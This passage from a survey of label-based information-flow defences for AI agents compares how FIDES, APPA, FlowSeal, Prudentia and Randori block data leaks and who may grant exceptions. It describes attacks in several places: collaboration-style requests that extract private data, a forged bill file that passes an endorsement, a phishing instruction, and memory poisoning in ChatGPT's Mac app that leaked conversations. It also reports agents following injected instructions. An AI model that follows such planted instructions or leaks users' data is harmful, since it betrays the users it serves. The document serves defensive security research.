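They also ran two versions of FIDES with policies they had written, and attacks on Bench-Corp succeeded between 26% and 35% of the time. The policies lacked several rules the scenarios needed, such as rules specifying exactly who may receive each document. Because a rival team chose that configuration, the result is weak evidence against FIDES, but it does illustrate how little labels achieve without the right policy.

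APPA's guarantee applies only if each tool's description is accurate and the code that checks labels, formats and permissions works. Even then, a child branch can return a false value in the correct format, and discarding the branch doesn't undo an email it has already sent.

### FlowSeal and requests that look like ordinary work

Labels can also protect against people who mislead an assistant without planting any instructions for it. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, September 2026) studies outsiders who seek private information through what looks like normal collaboration. An outsider can ask the assistant to fill in its part of a shared document, or to delete the wrong entries from a list so that the remaining ones reveal the private information. An outsider can also make the request in one place and have the assistant write the information in another.

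These approaches still extracted between 43.8% and 75.6% of the private items when an existing defence told the model to check for consent before answering a request for information. The model often didn't recognise that anyone was making a request.

Shim and colleagues built FlowSeal, which controls where private data can go without relying on the agent's judgment. Each private record has a label showing its owner and permitted recipients. Ordinary software tracks which records the agent has read and intercepts every attempt to write or share something. It allows messages to approved recipients and blocks messages to forbidden ones. If the recipient is unknown, a separate model compares the proposed message with the private records and returns only "safe" or "blocked".

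In simulated office tasks, mostly with DeepSeek-V3.2, FlowSeal reduced leaks to between 0% and 3.3% across eight kinds of attack. It completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defences, which leaked far more. The gap was much wider in tests where the owner would consent to sharing if asked. FlowSeal delivered only 32.7% of the requested items in those tests, while the other defences delivered between 61.0% and 85.6%. Agents using FlowSeal also asked for consent less often.

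Shim and colleagues prove that no private record can reach an unauthorised recipient unless the separate model wrongly answers "safe". The proof assumes that someone has registered the right records and that the tools are honest. It does not cover prompt injection, the main threat that CaMeL and FIDES address. Shim and colleagues suggest that a model enforces the policies in FIDES, but Costa and colleagues describe a fixed check outside the model.

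### Who may grant an exception

Because labels only become more restrictive, a useful system needs authorised exceptions. Declassification lowers a secrecy label, for example when a company publishes its total wage bill but not the individual salaries. Endorsement marks untrusted data as trusted. A user might read a supplier's email and confirm that the agent may act on it.

The systems give this power to different people or programs:

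| System | Who grants the exception | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Prudentia, built on FIDES by Kolluri and colleagues | The user | One piece of untrusted data |
| Randori, the agent built by Garby and colleagues | The planning model, before it reads untrusted data | Values named in the plan |
| APPA | A person, fixed rule or model with stated limits | One exact tool call |
| FlowSeal | A separate model, or the data's owner | One message, or chosen records for one recipient |

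A broad exception saves time, but the person granting it has to check more carefully. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with ten tasks for the agent. If the user endorses the email, the agent can do all ten after asking once, but the user has to notice if one of them is malicious. Prudentia doesn't offer declassification, because whether to release private information depends on the recipient and the occasion. Its designers prefer to ask the user about each message. APPA's exceptions are also narrow, since each applies to one call and leaves every label unchanged.

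Two of 1,296 attempted attacks on Randori succeeded, both through an endorsement. The user had asked the agent to pay a bill described in a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. When Randori couldn't endorse data, it blocked the attack, but it also couldn't pay a genuine bill described in such a file. Labels can't separate the genuine file from the forged one because both come from the same untrusted source.

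FlowSeal's results show how much can depend on a model that grants exceptions. When Shim and colleagues replaced the separate model with a rule that always blocked messages to unknown recipients, leakage through shared documents was only 1.3%, but the agent completed none of the harmless tasks. With a rule that always allowed these messages, it completed 79.4% of the tasks and leaked 24.9%. With the model, it completed 72.4% and leaked 0.5%. That is a good result, but it is a measured average, and Shim and colleagues report that rephrased secrets can get past the model. The model's decision is therefore still a soft limit, even though the interceptor ensures that the check always happens.

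Relabeling a document as "trusted" because a classifier found no injection in it has the same weakness. A digital signature is stronger evidence of where a document came from, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that a known origin doesn't make the contents safe or correct.

Treating the user as trusted can also amount to an exception. In Anthropic's February phishing test, the harmful instruction came from an employee, so these systems would have labelled it as trusted. A policy that required only a trusted decision would have allowed the credentials to be sent. Costa and colleagues also describe a stricter policy that also requires the recipient to be a permitted reader. With correct labels, that policy would have blocked the message to the outside address, whoever requested it. Prudentia allows a message that meets either condition, which is more convenient but would not have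 stopped this theft.

### What an agent remembers

Labels also have to persist between sessions. If an agent's memory stores a sentence without its label, the model may treat a stranger's words as the user's own in the next session.

A flaw in ChatGPT's Mac app let an attack persist across sessions, presumably because the app treated all its memories as a reliable record of the user's preferences, including those planted by an untrusted page. In later sessions, the planted memories led the app to request an invisible image from the attacker's server. The image's web address contained the user's conversation, so the request sent the conversation to the attacker.

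Labels could have stopped this attack in two places. If the memory made from the page had been labeled untrusted, any session that loaded it would have been untrusted from the start, and a policy could have blocked that session from contacting an unknown server. The user's conversation should also have had a secrecy label that left the attacker's server off the list of permitted readers, so that the system could have refused to send it there. Stopping an attack that sent nothing out, such as one that deleted files, would have required the label on the memory.

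Keeping labels on stored memories carries label explosion into every later session. If an agent loads one untrusted memory each morning, that memory could block payments and messages all day. The agent can avoid some of these blocks by storing a label with each entry and loading only the entries it needs, or by keeping untrusted entries in variables, as FIDES does. The software also has to carry labels into the summaries that replace older parts of a long conversation.

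On the memory tasks in AgentThreatBench, APPA completed 71 of 150 runs under ordinary prompts, although more than half of its failures were correct answers that lacked the exact wording the scoring program required. One FIDES configuration completed all 150, but its policy didn't check what passed from memory to the user. When the prompts encouraged the models to follow instructions they found in the data, 103 of 150 attacks on that configuration succeeded, while none succeeded against APPA.
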